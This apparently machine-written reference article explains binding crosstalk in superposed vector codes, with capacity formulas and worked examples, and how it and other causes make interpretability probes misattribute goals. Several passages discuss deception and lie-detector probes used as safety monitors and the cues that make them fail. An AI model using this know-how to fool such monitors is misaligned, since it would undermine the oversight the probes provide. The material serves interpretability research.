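# Binding crosstalk as a source of false attributions in interpretability probes

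## Roles, fillers and what a probe reads

Binding crosstalk is interference between pairs of items, such as an agent and its goal or an object and its colour, when a neural network stores several pairs in the same vector. It can mislead a probe, a small classifier (usually linear) that researchers train to read a property from the numbers inside a network. For example, a probe for one agent's goal may pick up part of another agent's goal. The mathematics of this interference is well developed and comes from hyperdimensional computing, the study of calculation with very long vectors. Researchers have largely inferred that it applies to language models, and several other faults can produce the same error.

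### Activations, the residual stream and probes

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers). The numbers it computes while making its prediction are called its activations.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the name "residual stream" to the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position and updates layer by layer. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have written. Its width, the number of dimensions, runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large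 ones. Attention heads, which are parts of the layers, copy information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the word "keep" may also hold facts about a person whose name came ten words earlier. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, so space in the stream is probably scarce.

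A common working assumption is that such a vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors, with one direction for each feature. Superposition means storing several vectors by adding them into one, though interpretability researchers often use the word more narrowly, for the case where a network has more features than dimensions. The features remain readable as long as their directions are nearly perpendicular, because the inner product of the sum with one direction is then roughly the weight of that feature. A space of D dimensions can hold only D exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with D.

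A linear probe uses this geometry. For each possible answer, it multiplies each component of the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, then reports the answer with the highest total. The probe learns from labelled examples while the network stays frozen. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a diagnostic technique with Alain and Bengio in 2016 and have since become active safety monitors for high-stakes interactions and deceptive intent. Such a monitor often has to report who is doing something as well as what they are doing. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) points out that "the model intends to deceive the user" and "the user intends to deceive the model" involve the same concepts, but only the first describes a misbehaving model.

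### Why a plain sum loses the pairing

In the sentence "Alice wants to delete the records, Bob wants to keep them," Alice and Bob are roles, or places in a structure, and the goals "delete" and "keep" are the fillers that occupy them. Exchanging the goals gives "Alice wants to keep the records, Bob wants to delete them." The two sentences form a swapped pair because they contain the same concepts with exchanged bindings.

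Suppose that a network represents each sentence by adding one vector for each of the four concepts that matter. Wanting and the records appear in both sentences and make no difference. The sums are:

Original: *alice* + *delete* + *bob* + *keep*

Swapped: *alice* + *keep* + *bob* + *delete*

Addition ignores order, so the original sentence and the swapped one have the same vector. A probe is a function of that vector, so it must give the same output about Alice for both sentences, and over a set of swapped pairs it will be right exactly half the time. This holds for a linear probe and for a deep network with unlimited training data. The same probe could still detect without error that somebody wants to delete something.

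The proof requires each concept to contribute the same vector, with the same weight, to both sentences. If the network used a slightly different vector for "delete" whenever Alice did the deleting, the sums would differ, and that difference would be a form of binding.

*A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem, under the name "superposition catastrophe", to work in the 1980s. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates it with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024), averaging the word vectors of a phrase has the same problem.

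### Binding by outer product

Binding combines a role vector with a filler vector so that the result depends on the pairing, and unbinding uses the role to recover the filler from that result. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed binding with the tensor product, which for two vectors is the outer product, a table of every filler component multiplied by every role component. Adding the bound pairs together then puts them in superposition.

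Original: *delete* ⊗ *alice* + *keep* ⊗ *bob*

Swapped: *keep* ⊗ *alice* + *delete* ⊗ *bob*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (*delete* − *keep*) ⊗ (*alice* − *bob*). This is zero only if the two goals have the same vector or the two agents do, so otherwise the sentences have different codes.

Two-component vectors are enough to show the difference between a plain sum and an outer-product code. Let *alice* be (1, 0), *bob* (0, 1), *delete* (1, 1) and *keep* (1, −1). The original sentence pairs *alice* with *delete* and *bob* with *keep*, and the swapped sentence exchanges the verbs. The plain sum is (3, 1) for both sentences. The outer-product code is a table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the original, and rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) for the swapped sentence. Multiplying the table by *alice* gives its first column, which is (1, 1), or *delete*, for the original and (1, −1),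 or *keep*, for the swapped sentence.

Roles in a real network need not be perpendicular. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, set out the condition for exact recovery: the role vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For each role there is then an unbinding vector whose inner product is 1 with that role and 0 with all the rest, and multiplying the table by it returns the filler with no remainder. A cruder reader uses the role vector itself. If *alice* and *bob* have length 1 and the cosine between them is ρ, the role similarity, multiplying the original table by *alice* yields

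*delete* + ρ *keep*.

The second term is crosstalk, the part of a readout that comes from stored pairs other than the one being read. When ρ is 0.3, the readout for Alice includes nearly a third of Bob's goal. Both methods of reading use the same stored table, so the amount of crosstalk depends on how the pairs are read as well as how they are stored.

Zhang and McCoy also show that a linear probe can be an unbinding operation. If the activations are a linear transformation of a tensor product code, then recovering the code, unbinding a role and comparing the result with each candidate filler are all linear steps, so they combine into one set of probe weights. The probes they constructed this way for digit sequences and simple subject-verb-object sentences largely matched ordinary trained probes.

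### Binding without longer vectors

The outer product of two vectors with 4,096 components each is a table of almost 17 million numbers, and binding in a third vector multiplies the size again. Hyperdimensional computing, also called vector symbolic architectures, is a family of methods that keep the bound result the same length as the vectors being bound. Kleyko and colleagues suggest thinking of these methods as tensor products compressed into fewer dimensions in a way that preserves some of their useful properties. They typically represent symbols as long random vectors, which are almost perpendicular to one another by chance.

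Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute model of 1998 has perhaps the simplest binding operation. In its common version every component is +1 or −1, and binding (written ⊙) multiplies two vectors component by component. This keeps only the diagonal of the outer-product table. Since each component times itself is 1, a second multiplication by the same role undoes the first. Eight components suffice for the running example:

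| Vector | Components |
|---|---|
| *alice* | +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 |
| *bob* | +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| *delete* | +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1 |
| *keep* | −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Original: *alice* ⊙ *delete* + *bob* ⊙ *keep* | 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0 |
| Swapped: *alice* ⊙ *keep* + *bob* ⊙ *delete* | 0, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0, +2, 0 |

The two codes differ only in the seventh position. Multiplying the original code by *alice* and taking inner products with the two goals gives "delete" a score of 4 and "keep" a score of 0. The same calculation for the swapped sentence gives 0 and 4, so a difference in one position is enough to reverse the scores.

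Alice's goal would have scored 8 if hers had been the only pair stored. The missing 4 is crosstalk. Unbinding the original with *alice* returns *delete* plus the residue *alice* ⊙ *bob* ⊙ *keep*, which happens to point partly away from *delete*. In vectors with thousands of components, such chance overlaps are small relative to the score, and a clean-up step usually removes them by replacing the noisy result with the most similar vector in a list of known symbols. The residue's inner product with *keep* equals the inner product of *alice* and *bob*, which is zero in this table. As with the outer product, the similarity between the roles therefore determines how much the result leaks toward Bob's goal.

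A linear probe can also do this reading if the question is fixed in advance. To test for "Alice wants to delete", its weights need only equal *alice* ⊙ *delete*. Testing for agents or goals absent from the probe's training data is harder, because the correct weights change with the agent and goal. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also tested a quadratic probe, which can multiply activation components together.

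Whether trained networks use any of these operations is a separate matter. The survey by Wattenberg and Viégas sorts the proposals into three broad classes according to whether they bind with matrices, with tensors or with references across tokens, as when two tokens carry a matching identifier. Tensor methods have no obvious counterpart in deep-learning architectures, in their view, and the evidence they cite is mixed: a study of the image-text model CLIP came out largely negative, while recurrent networks gave some positive signs. Matrix binding looks closer to what a transformer does. Each role has its own matrix, the matrix multiplies the filler, and the products add up:

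*M*₁ *delete* + *M*₂ *keep*,

where *M*₁ belongs to Alice and *M*₂ to Bob. Each matrix acts as a slot, and attention layers do something similar when they transform information from one token and add it to the stream of another.

Under matrix binding, the concept "delete" has two directions, *M*₁ *delete* and *M*₂ *delete*, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A probe that learns only the first detects that Alice wants to delete. A probe whose training examples mix both agents under a single label may learn the sum of the two directions. It will then detect deletion whichever agent wants it, even though the stream represents the two agents separately. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural and idealized, and they wrote the survey partly to call for experiments.

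### Five causes of a false attribution

A false attribution is a probe report that links a filler to a role it is not bound to in the input. For example, a probe might report that Alice wants to delete the records when the input was the swapped sentence. In this case the wrong answer is also a rival filler, one that is present in the input but bound to a different role. Crosstalk between bound pairs, the subject of this reference report, can cause false attributions. Other possible causes are concepts stored without binding, a correct record of some other entity, a model that has itself mixed up the pairs, and a shortcut in the probe's training data.

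An error is crosstalk only if the vector holds the right bindings and the readout fails to isolate one of them. The probe should read Alice's goal correctly when hers is the only binding in the vector, and get gradually worse as the load K (the number of bindings stored together in one vector) rises or the roles become more alike. Similar roles bias the errors toward the filler bound to the rival role, whereas chance overlap among random vectors spreads them over all the candidates. Reading with an exact unbinding vector instead of the bare role should reduce these errors.

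If a probe reads from a place that contains concepts but no bindings, the proof about plain sums applies. The probe gives the same output for both members of a swapped pair, even with only two agents present, and a more powerful probe does no better. Dawlah and colleagues found something close to this in part of the residual stream. In three models from the Qwen and Gemma families, they examined a "workspace", a small subspace that earlier researchers had singled out because its contents translate readily into words. Their sentences swapped who did what to whom, as in a doctor treating a nurse and a nurse treating a doctor. A linear probe on the full stream at the end of the sentence recovered the roles with an accuracy of 0.975 to 0.989, where chance is 0.50. On the workspace, accuracy was 0.573 to 0.587, no better than on a random subspace of the same size, and nonlinear probes did not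 beat that control either.

Removing the ten most active workspace directions did damage role assignment in one of the three models, so the subspace matters for binding in at least that model. The near-perfect figures for the full stream come from tests on the same noun pairs the probe was trained on. On a new pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283, below chance. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can miss a binding the model has because of where it reads.

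A probe may also read accurate information about the wrong character. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each described in four sentences that implied a trait without naming it. At the full stops in one character's description, they could decode both that character's trait and the previous character's. The two readings used largely separate directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the probe weights. They did not test this, but it follows that if Alice came just before Bob, a probe that had learned the previous-character direction would accurately report Alice's goal at Bob's tokens, and a researcher would attribute it to Bob. This error would appear as a confident output that matches one particular neighbour and changes when the characters are reordered or the probe is applied at a different token, whereas there is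 no particular reason to expect crosstalk to favour the previous character.

Sometimes the error is in the model rather than the probe. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the passage "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. Many capable models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, struggled with the question, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. When a probe on one of the struggling models reports that Bob prepares food, it may be describing the model's state accurately. One can check this by asking the model and seeing whether its answer contains the same mistake.

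That check has limits, because a model can hold a binding and fail to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, listed eight entities with an obligation for each and asked 16 models about one of them. In the 14 models that failed often enough to measure, a linear probe's accuracy on the wrongly answered trials was on average 0.196 above the chance rate of 0.125. To confirm that the probe was reading bindings, they changed only the entity in the question, and in all but one of the models the probe's answer matched the new entity's obligation more often than chance. Still, the median accuracy on failed trials was 0.29, so in a typical model the probe also missed most of those bindings.

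Agreement between a probe and the model makes a fault confined to the probe less likely, but it does not rule out crosstalk. The model's layers also read the residual stream through linear projections, so interference strong enough to cause errors in a probe could cause errors in those layers too.

The remaining cause lies in the training data. If the first-named agent is the one who deletes in every training text, a probe can score perfectly by learning which name comes first. It will then still pick the first agent when the goals are swapped. This type of error follows the cue, here name order, when the cue and the binding disagree. It persists even when the text contains only one pair, so that no other pair can interfere.

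The clearest evidence for such shortcuts comes from probes for lying and deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three sets of examples in which truth conflicted with a property that usually accompanies it: the likelihood of the response, agreement with a persona's belief, or compliance with an instruction. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choice was between a correct 13 in round brackets and an incorrect 11 in square brackets. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6 percent of the variance in their deception probes' performance to the choice of training prompt. The bracket test has no second agent to whom the number could be attributed, so binding crosstalk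 between agents cannot explain a probe's failure on it.

Other cases are harder to classify. *Position* (2026) reports that existing deception probes often raised false alarms when a model merely recited or translated a deceptive line it was given. The paper explains this as the probes responding to surface cues and framing. But the same false alarms would occur if a probe read a correct record of the character's deceit and attributed that deceit to the model.

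## How many bindings a random code can hold

In the eight-component example, one other pair halved the score of Alice's goal. Longer vectors are less sensitive to this interference. For random codes, one can calculate how often a readout picks the wrong filler from the vector's width d, the load K and the number V of candidate fillers. A trained network does not necessarily use random codes, so for language models the calculated error rate is a baseline for comparing measurements.

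### Signal and noise

Let Alice be role *r*₁ with goal *f*₁, Bob role *r*₂ with goal *f*₂, and so on up to K pairs. Every vector has d components, each +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of all the others. Multiply-Add-Permute binding stores the pairs as

*x* = *r*₁ ⊙ *f*₁ + *r*₂ ⊙ *f*₂ + *r*₃ ⊙ *f*₃ + … (K terms).

Multiplying by Alice's role cancels it from the first term:

*r*₁ ⊙ *x* = *f*₁ + *r*₁ ⊙ *r*₂ ⊙ *f*₂ + *r*₁ ⊙ *r*₃ ⊙ *f*₃ + …

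Unbinding returns her goal intact, plus K − 1 crosstalk terms. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) gives the same decomposition for fixed-width binding in general: in many architectures, unbinding is exact for a single pair, but with several pairs it returns the filler plus pseudo-random noise.

The readout takes the inner product of this vector with each candidate goal. For the true goal, the first term contributes exactly d. Each crosstalk term contributes a sum of d numbers that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, which has mean 0 and standard deviation √d. The variances of the K − 1 sums add up, so the true goal's score has mean d and standard deviation √((K − 1)d).

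For a wrong candidate, the first term is also noise, so the candidate's score averages 0, with a standard deviation of √(Kd). This holds whether the candidate is Bob's goal or a goal that nobody in the text has. For Bob's goal, the second term contributes the inner product of the two roles, as in the eight-component example, but when the roles are unrelated, that inner product is also a sum of coin flips.

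With eight pairs in a 128-dimensional vector, Alice's goal scores about 128, and the other candidates score around 0 with a standard deviation of about 32. Her goal is therefore about four standard deviations above a typical wrong answer. The signal grows in proportion to the dimension d and the noise only to √d, so quadrupling d increases this gap to about eight standard deviations.

The crosstalk in this example is √7, or about 2.6, times as long as the true goal *f*₁, and the cosine between the unbound vector and *f*₁ is only about 0.35. A probe can still be accurate on a vector that is mostly crosstalk, because the crosstalk points in no particular direction and only the small part of it that lies along a candidate affects that candidate's score.

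*TANSAR* (2026) gives two limits on how many pairs an outer-product memory can hold. Keeping the overall crosstalk within a fixed tolerance limits the memory to on the order of d pairs. Decoding by choosing the nearest of V candidates works for far more, roughly d²/(2 log V) pairs when the codes are random. With d = 2,048 and a few thousand candidates, that is about 250,000 pairs. In the paper's experiments, decoding stayed correct beyond d pairs while the crosstalk kept growing as the theorem predicts.

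Once a network's vectors are set, the crosstalk in a given combination of pairs is fixed, so reading the same vector again gives the same error. This makes "noise" a slightly misleading word for it. The probabilities below apply across many combinations of pairs or many random draws of the vectors.

### The accuracy formula

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, worked out how often the true filler receives the highest score. They analysed networks that store a sequence of symbols by binding each symbol to its position, and showed that several hyperdimensional architectures are special cases. With d for the width, K for the load and V for the number of candidates (N, M and D in their paper), the probability of a correct readout is

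p = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)^(V−1) dh, where s = √(d/K).

The sensitivity, s, is the gap between the average scores of the true filler and a wrong one, measured in standard deviations. It equals d/√(Kd). The variable h is how far the true filler's score lies above its average in a particular case, in the same units, and φ(h) is the normal (bell-curve) density at h. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(h + s) is the probability that one wrong candidate scores below the true filler. All V − 1 wrong candidates must do so, which is why Φ(h + s) is raised to the power V − 1. The integral averages the result over every possible h.

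If s is 0, the stored vector gives no information and p equals 1/V, the rate of a random guess. With only two candidates, the integral reduces to Φ(s/√2).

For eight candidates, where a random guess is right 12.5 percent of the time, the formula gives:

| Width per binding (d/K) | Sensitivity (s) | Width needed for 8 bindings | Correct readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 16 | 52.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 71.1% |
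| 8 | 2.83 | 64 | 89.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 128 | 98.6% |
| 32 | 5.66 | 256 | 99.98% |
| 64 | 8 | 512 | all but about 1 in 20 million |

The formula uses a spread of √(Kd) for both the true filler and the wrong ones. For ±1 codes, the true filler's exact spread is √((K − 1)d). With the exact value, accuracy is about 72 percent instead of 71 at d = 32, and still about 99 percent at d = 128.

The formula depends only on the ratio of width to load, so the table also describes a vector of fixed width as more pairs are added. A 128-dimensional vector gives 99.98 percent correct readouts with four pairs, 98.6 percent with eight, 89.4 percent with 16 and 71.1 percent with 32.

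The number of candidates matters much less than the load. When errors are rare, Frady and colleagues approximate the required sensitivity by

s² ≈ 4[ln(V − 1) − ln(2ε)],

where ε is the error rate. This overstates the requirement somewhat, and they also give a tighter version. By the tighter version, eight bindings with a 1 percent error rate need about 142 dimensions if there are eight candidates and about 289 if there are 1,000. Doubling the load to 16 while keeping eight candidates takes about 284. A 125-fold increase in the number of possible goals thus costs about as much width as twice as many agents.

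Picking the highest score tolerates more crosstalk than any other way of reading the vector. A safety monitor might instead test each goal separately and raise an alarm whenever a score passes a threshold. Suppose the vector holds the goals of eight other agents and nothing for Alice, d is 128, and the threshold is halfway between 0 and d. Each candidate goal has a 2.3 percent chance of passing by accident. Across eight candidates, the chance of falsely attributing at least one goal to Alice is about 17 percent, whereas picking the highest score at the same sensitivity would go wrong only 1.4 percent of the time. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but makes the probe miss more real goals.

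The formula also assumes that the network stores every pair at the same strength. If pair i has strength *w*ᵢ, the same derivation gives Alice a sensitivity of *w*₁√d divided by the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. For eight pairs in 128 dimensions, halving the strength of Alice's pair lowers her sensitivity from 4 to 2.1, which makes her readout about as poor as in the second row of the table. Unrelated content in the vector has the same effect as additional pairs. Frady and colleagues similarly conclude that independent neuron noise added at every step lowers the sensitivity by a constant factor, as a higher load would.

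The other conditions concern the codes. The components must be independent within and between vectors and come from the same distribution. Binding has to preserve their mean and variance and turn a symbol's vector into one that looks unrelated to the original. For large K, the formula is the same whatever the distribution's shape, whether the components are ±1 or normally distributed.

### Proved bounds on the width

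The accuracy formula relies on a normal approximation and describes one readout at a time. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove bounds that do not need the approximation and that cover all readouts at once. They begin with bundles, which are plain sums of symbols without roles, and ask how wide the vector must be for a test to decide correctly, for every one of V symbols, whether it is among the K in the sum. A width proportional to

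K log(V/δ)

is enough to achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of codes.

Their proof treats the bundle as a projection. The stored symbols are represented by a list of V entries, with a 1 for each of the K stored symbols and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying this list by a random matrix of +1s and −1s, with one column per symbol, produces the bundle. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections, a suitably scaled matrix with a number of rows proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² preserves the inner product of two lists to within ε times the product of their lengths. The list for the bundle has length √K and the list for a single symbol has length 1. Their true inner product is 1 if the symbol is in the bundle and 0 otherwise, so rounding removes any error below one half. Keeping the error below one half requires ε to be slightly less than 1/(2√K),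 which makes 1/ε² about 4K. Testing all V symbols instead of one adds a factor of V inside the logarithm.

Bound pairs are harder to analyse because their codes are not independent. In a ±1 code, multiplying *a* ⊙ *b* by *b* ⊙ *c* gives exactly *a* ⊙ *c*, so three pairs with shared members can line up in a way that three random vectors would not. Clarkson and colleagues track these dependencies by representing the pairs as edges of a graph. For arbitrary pairs, they prove that a width proportional to log³(K/(εδ))/ε² preserves the length of the sum to within a fraction ε. With ε near 1/√K, as in the argument for bundles, this bound suggests that checking for one particular pair takes a width of about K times the cube of a logarithm.

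The cubed logarithm goes away if the keys and values come from separate sets and each key occurs in only one pair, as in the running example, where every agent has exactly one goal. A width proportional to K log(V/δ) is then enough again. Clarkson and colleagues prove this for a version of Multiply-Add-Permute that rounds each component of the sum to +1 or −1, breaking ties at random.

These theorems establish how the width has to grow, but the widths they guarantee are larger than necessary. For a rounded bundle of eight symbols out of 1,000, with a 1 percent chance of any mistake, the constants in their proof give about 5,500 dimensions. The formula of Frady and colleagues gives 289 for getting a single readout right 99 percent of the time. The first criterion is stricter, but most of the gap probably comes from loose inequalities in the proof.

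### How the architectures differ

How much information rounding loses depends on when the network rounds. If it adds ten random ±1 vectors and rounds once at the end, each component of the result matches a given stored vector about 62 percent of the time. If it rounds after every addition, agreement with the first vector moves halfway to chance at each step. Clarkson and colleagues give the probability of a match as 1/2 + 1/2^r after r vectors, which is 50.1 percent for ten. An unrounded sum is not biased against earlier vectors.

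Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, compared eleven implementations by simulation. They drew 1,000 random vectors, added up between 2 and 50 of them, and searched the full set for the vectors most similar to the sum. In every implementation, the number of dimensions needed for 99 percent accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of vectors added, as the theory predicts. Dense binary codes, in which about half the components are 1, needed the most dimensions, and real-valued codes needed slightly fewer. Codes with complex-number components and sparse binary codes, in which nearly all components are 0, needed the fewest. When they fixed the number of added vectors at ten and enlarged the set of candidates, the implementations ranked in the same order and the required number of dimensions grew only logarithmically.

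Some of these differences come from how dimensions are counted. Schlegel and colleagues warn that comparing architectures by number of dimensions favours those that use more memory per dimension. Frady and colleagues count a complex component as two numbers, its real and imaginary parts, and with that count the same formula holds for complex codes as for the rest. They also found that setting many components of a code to zero shrinks signal and noise alike, so the sensitivity stays the same until some vectors have no nonzero components left. In the sparse binary codes that did so well in the comparison, by contrast, a component of the combined vector is 1 if it is 1 in any of the inputs, no matter how many.

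Sparse codes also need their own binding operation, because the component-wise product of two sparse vectors is likely to be zero everywhere. One solution is to shift the positions of the 1s in one vector by an amount that depends on the other. In a second experiment, Schlegel and colleagues stored up to 50 role-filler pairs in one vector and tried to recover every role and filler by unbinding. With one version of this shifting and with matrix binding, some retrievals failed even at widths that were generally sufficient.

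The outer product appears to hold far more pairs than any of these, but it also uses far more numbers. At d = 2,048 the table has about 4.2 million entries, so a capacity of 250,000 pairs means roughly 17 entries per pair. In the fixed-width calculation above, eight pairs with 1,000 candidates needed 289 components, or 36 per pair. The error criteria differ, but the storage per pair is of the same order. Clarkson and colleagues find a similar result for a variant of the Hopfield network, a classic model of associative memory that stores each vector's outer product with itself. Its capacity grows with the square of the width, apart from logarithmic factors, and so does its storage.

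### Simulations of the theory

Frady and colleagues tested the formula on sequences of 27 symbols (the letters and the space). They simulated ±1 codes bound by reordering their components, two kinds of code based on circular convolution (which compresses the outer product of two vectors to the width of one), complex codes bound by multiplication, and random codes bound by a random rotation. The simulated results followed the theory for every code, even at loads where a large share of the readouts were wrong.

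All these simulations use codes designed to satisfy the assumptions. There is a partial exception in an earlier version of the work, *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, where Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) also trained a recurrent network to find its own codes for the task. The trained network did no better than the random codes, whose capacity is about half a bit per neuron. Training therefore does not automatically produce a code with less crosstalk, at least in a small network that has to store arbitrary sequences of symbols.

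In *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) studied superposition to find out how many vehicles in a traffic scene one vector could represent. They generated 2n random vectors, added up the first n, and compared the sum with all 2n. They set two thresholds for cosine similarity that unrelated vectors rarely reach, a weak one of 2/√d and a strong one of 3/√d. They counted a sum as overloaded once most of its own members fell below the threshold.

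| Dimensions | Items at the weak threshold | Predicted (d/4) | Items at the strong threshold | Predicted (d/9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 50 | 64 | about 25 | 28 |
| 512 | about 100 | 128 | about 50 | 57 |
| 1,024 | about 200 | 256 | about 100 | 114 |

The predictions follow from the signal-to-noise calculation. The cosine between a sum of n random vectors and one of its members is about 1/√n, which falls to 3/√d when n reaches d/9 and to 2/√d when n reaches d/4. The measured limits are somewhat lower, but they are round figures read from plots, and they double when the width doubles, as predicted.

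Mirus and colleagues describe members and non-members as nearly indistinguishable at 256 dimensions once the sum contains more than 80 vectors, and their plots show heavy overlap at that point. But the formula implies that a member of an 80-vector sum still outscores a given non-member about 90 percent of the time. A probe that only has to choose between two goals can therefore remain fairly accurate on a vector that is over capacity for a probe with a fixed threshold.

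When the stored items were positions of objects instead of unrelated symbols, the limit at 256 dimensions fell to about ten per class of object, roughly half the figure for simple superposition. The scores of positions not in the scene also rose with the number of objects. One would expect this if neighbouring positions have similar codes, so that their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

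*Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) defines capacity more strictly, requiring a readout with no errors. For 20 vectors in the sum and 1,000 others in the system, the analysis shows that 899 dimensions are enough for an error-free readout at least 98.4 percent of the time, while simulations put the requirement between 350 and 900. For 1,000 vectors in the sum and a million others, the estimate is 90,000 dimensions.

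*Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) defines capacity as the largest number of key-value pairs for which all 30 random trials recall every pair. Codebooks of random normal and random binary values performed similarly, and a structured codebook designed for fast search had a capacity within a factor of two of theirs. A codebook built by Sylvester's method, whose vectors are exactly perpendicular, was less reliable at recalling all the pairs. Perpendicular fillers are therefore not enough, because the crosstalk terms must also behave like random noise at the readout, and those from a regular code may not.

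### Crosstalk and collisions

A collision occurs when two codes that should be unrelated happen to point in similar directions. Its probability depends on the width and on how many codes the system has drawn, but not on how many a given vector holds, whereas crosstalk depends on what else is in the vector.

Collisions between random codes are extremely rare in wide vectors. *Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) calculates the risk for sparse block codes, which divide a vector into blocks with a single 1 in each. Two codes collide if their similarity reaches about halfway between that of unrelated codes and that of identical ones. With 1,000 dimensions, one can draw around three billion codes before the chance of any collision reaches 1 in 10,000.

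As the number of dimensions grows, collisions between goal vectors also decline much faster than crosstalk errors. If a collision means a cosine of 0.5 or more, the chance of at least one collision among eight random ±1 goal vectors is about 9 percent at 32 dimensions and about 2 in 10 million at 128. At 128 dimensions, crosstalk among eight stored pairs still spoils 1.4 percent of the readouts.

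A collision between two goals produces a recognizable pattern of errors. If the codes for "delete" and "copy" have a cosine of 0.5, and Alice's goal to delete is the only pair in the vector, "delete" scores d and "copy" scores d/2, so the readout is still correct. As the load rises, "copy" becomes the most common wrong answer because it takes less noise to raise its score above that of "delete" than it does for any other candidate. This happens even in texts where nobody wants to copy, and moving the goals to different agents does not change it. When two roles collide instead, one agent's readout shifts toward the other agent's goal.

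### What the theory predicts for a probe

If a network stored agents and goals in a random ±1 code, a linear probe with weights *r*₁ ⊙ *f* for each candidate goal *f* would compute the same scores as unbinding, so the accuracy formula would apply to the probe unchanged.

A random code's errors would show no preference for goals in the text. Frady and colleagues note that each of the V − 1 wrong candidates is equally likely to be retrieved. If eight agents have eight different goals and there are 100 candidate goals, 7 of the 99 wrong answers are rival fillers, meaning goals that belong to another agent, so about 7 percent of errors should be rival fillers. Experimenters can observe this only if the options include goals that do not occur in the text. If the only options are the eight goals in the text, every error is a rival filler, whatever its cause.

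For codes combined by addition, accuracy would decline gradually as agents are added, along the curve in the first table. But the sparse binary codes in the comparison by Schlegel and colleagues went from almost perfect to very poor accuracy over a narrow range of widths, presumably because the combined vector fills up with 1s.

The errors would almost disappear at the widths of current language models. With 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 candidate goals and pairs of equal strength, the error rate reaches 1 percent only at about 113 pairs. For eight agents it would be far too small to measure, unless the vector also held unrelated content equivalent to about a hundred more pairs. If a probe on such a model confuses eight agents, a random code that uses the full width is a poor explanation. The bindings might occupy far fewer dimensions, the roles might be similar, or the cause might not be crosstalk.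 For instance, a probe that picks the right goal out of eight 89 percent of the time is as accurate as one reading a random code with only 64 dimensions.

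## When roles are similar and the probe is trained

When roles are random, Bob's goal is no more likely than any other wrong goal to appear in Alice's readout. The roles a network learns may share a large component, especially if the agents are of the same kind, such as two employees in one story. Bob's goal then leaks consistently into Alice's readout, and widening the vector does not average the leak away. A trained probe can often cancel the leak, but this adds noise and works only if the roles span enough dimensions and the training texts vary in the right way. Calculations without a named source are derived from the outer-product and ±1 codes, not measured on trained networks.

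### The bias from similar roles

Let the roles of Alice and Bob have cosine ρ. In a ±1 code, a cosine of 0.6 means the two roles agree in 80 percent of their components. Unbinding with Alice's role still returns her own goal plus crosstalk, but the part from Bob's pair now has an inner product of ρd with his goal. After every score is divided by d, the average is 1 for Alice's own goal, ρ for Bob's goal, and 0 for a goal that nobody has. As d grows, the spread around these averages shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but the averages don't change.

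Suppose a monitor attributes a goal to Alice whenever its score passes 0.5. At ρ = 0.6, Bob's goal is above the threshold on average, so the false alarm becomes more certain as the vector gets wider. With eight stored pairs, and only Bob's role similar to Alice's, the rates are:

| Width (d) | Bob's goal passes the threshold | A goal nobody has passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 2.3% |
| 512 | 80% | 0.003% |
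| 2,048 | 96% | effectively never |

A reader that picks the highest score does better, because Alice's goal still scores higher than Bob's by 1 − ρ on average. At 128 dimensions, Bob's goal outscores hers in about 10 percent of readouts, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for the goal of an agent whose role is perpendicular to hers. Reducing Bob's rate to 0.1 percent takes nearly six times as many dimensions.

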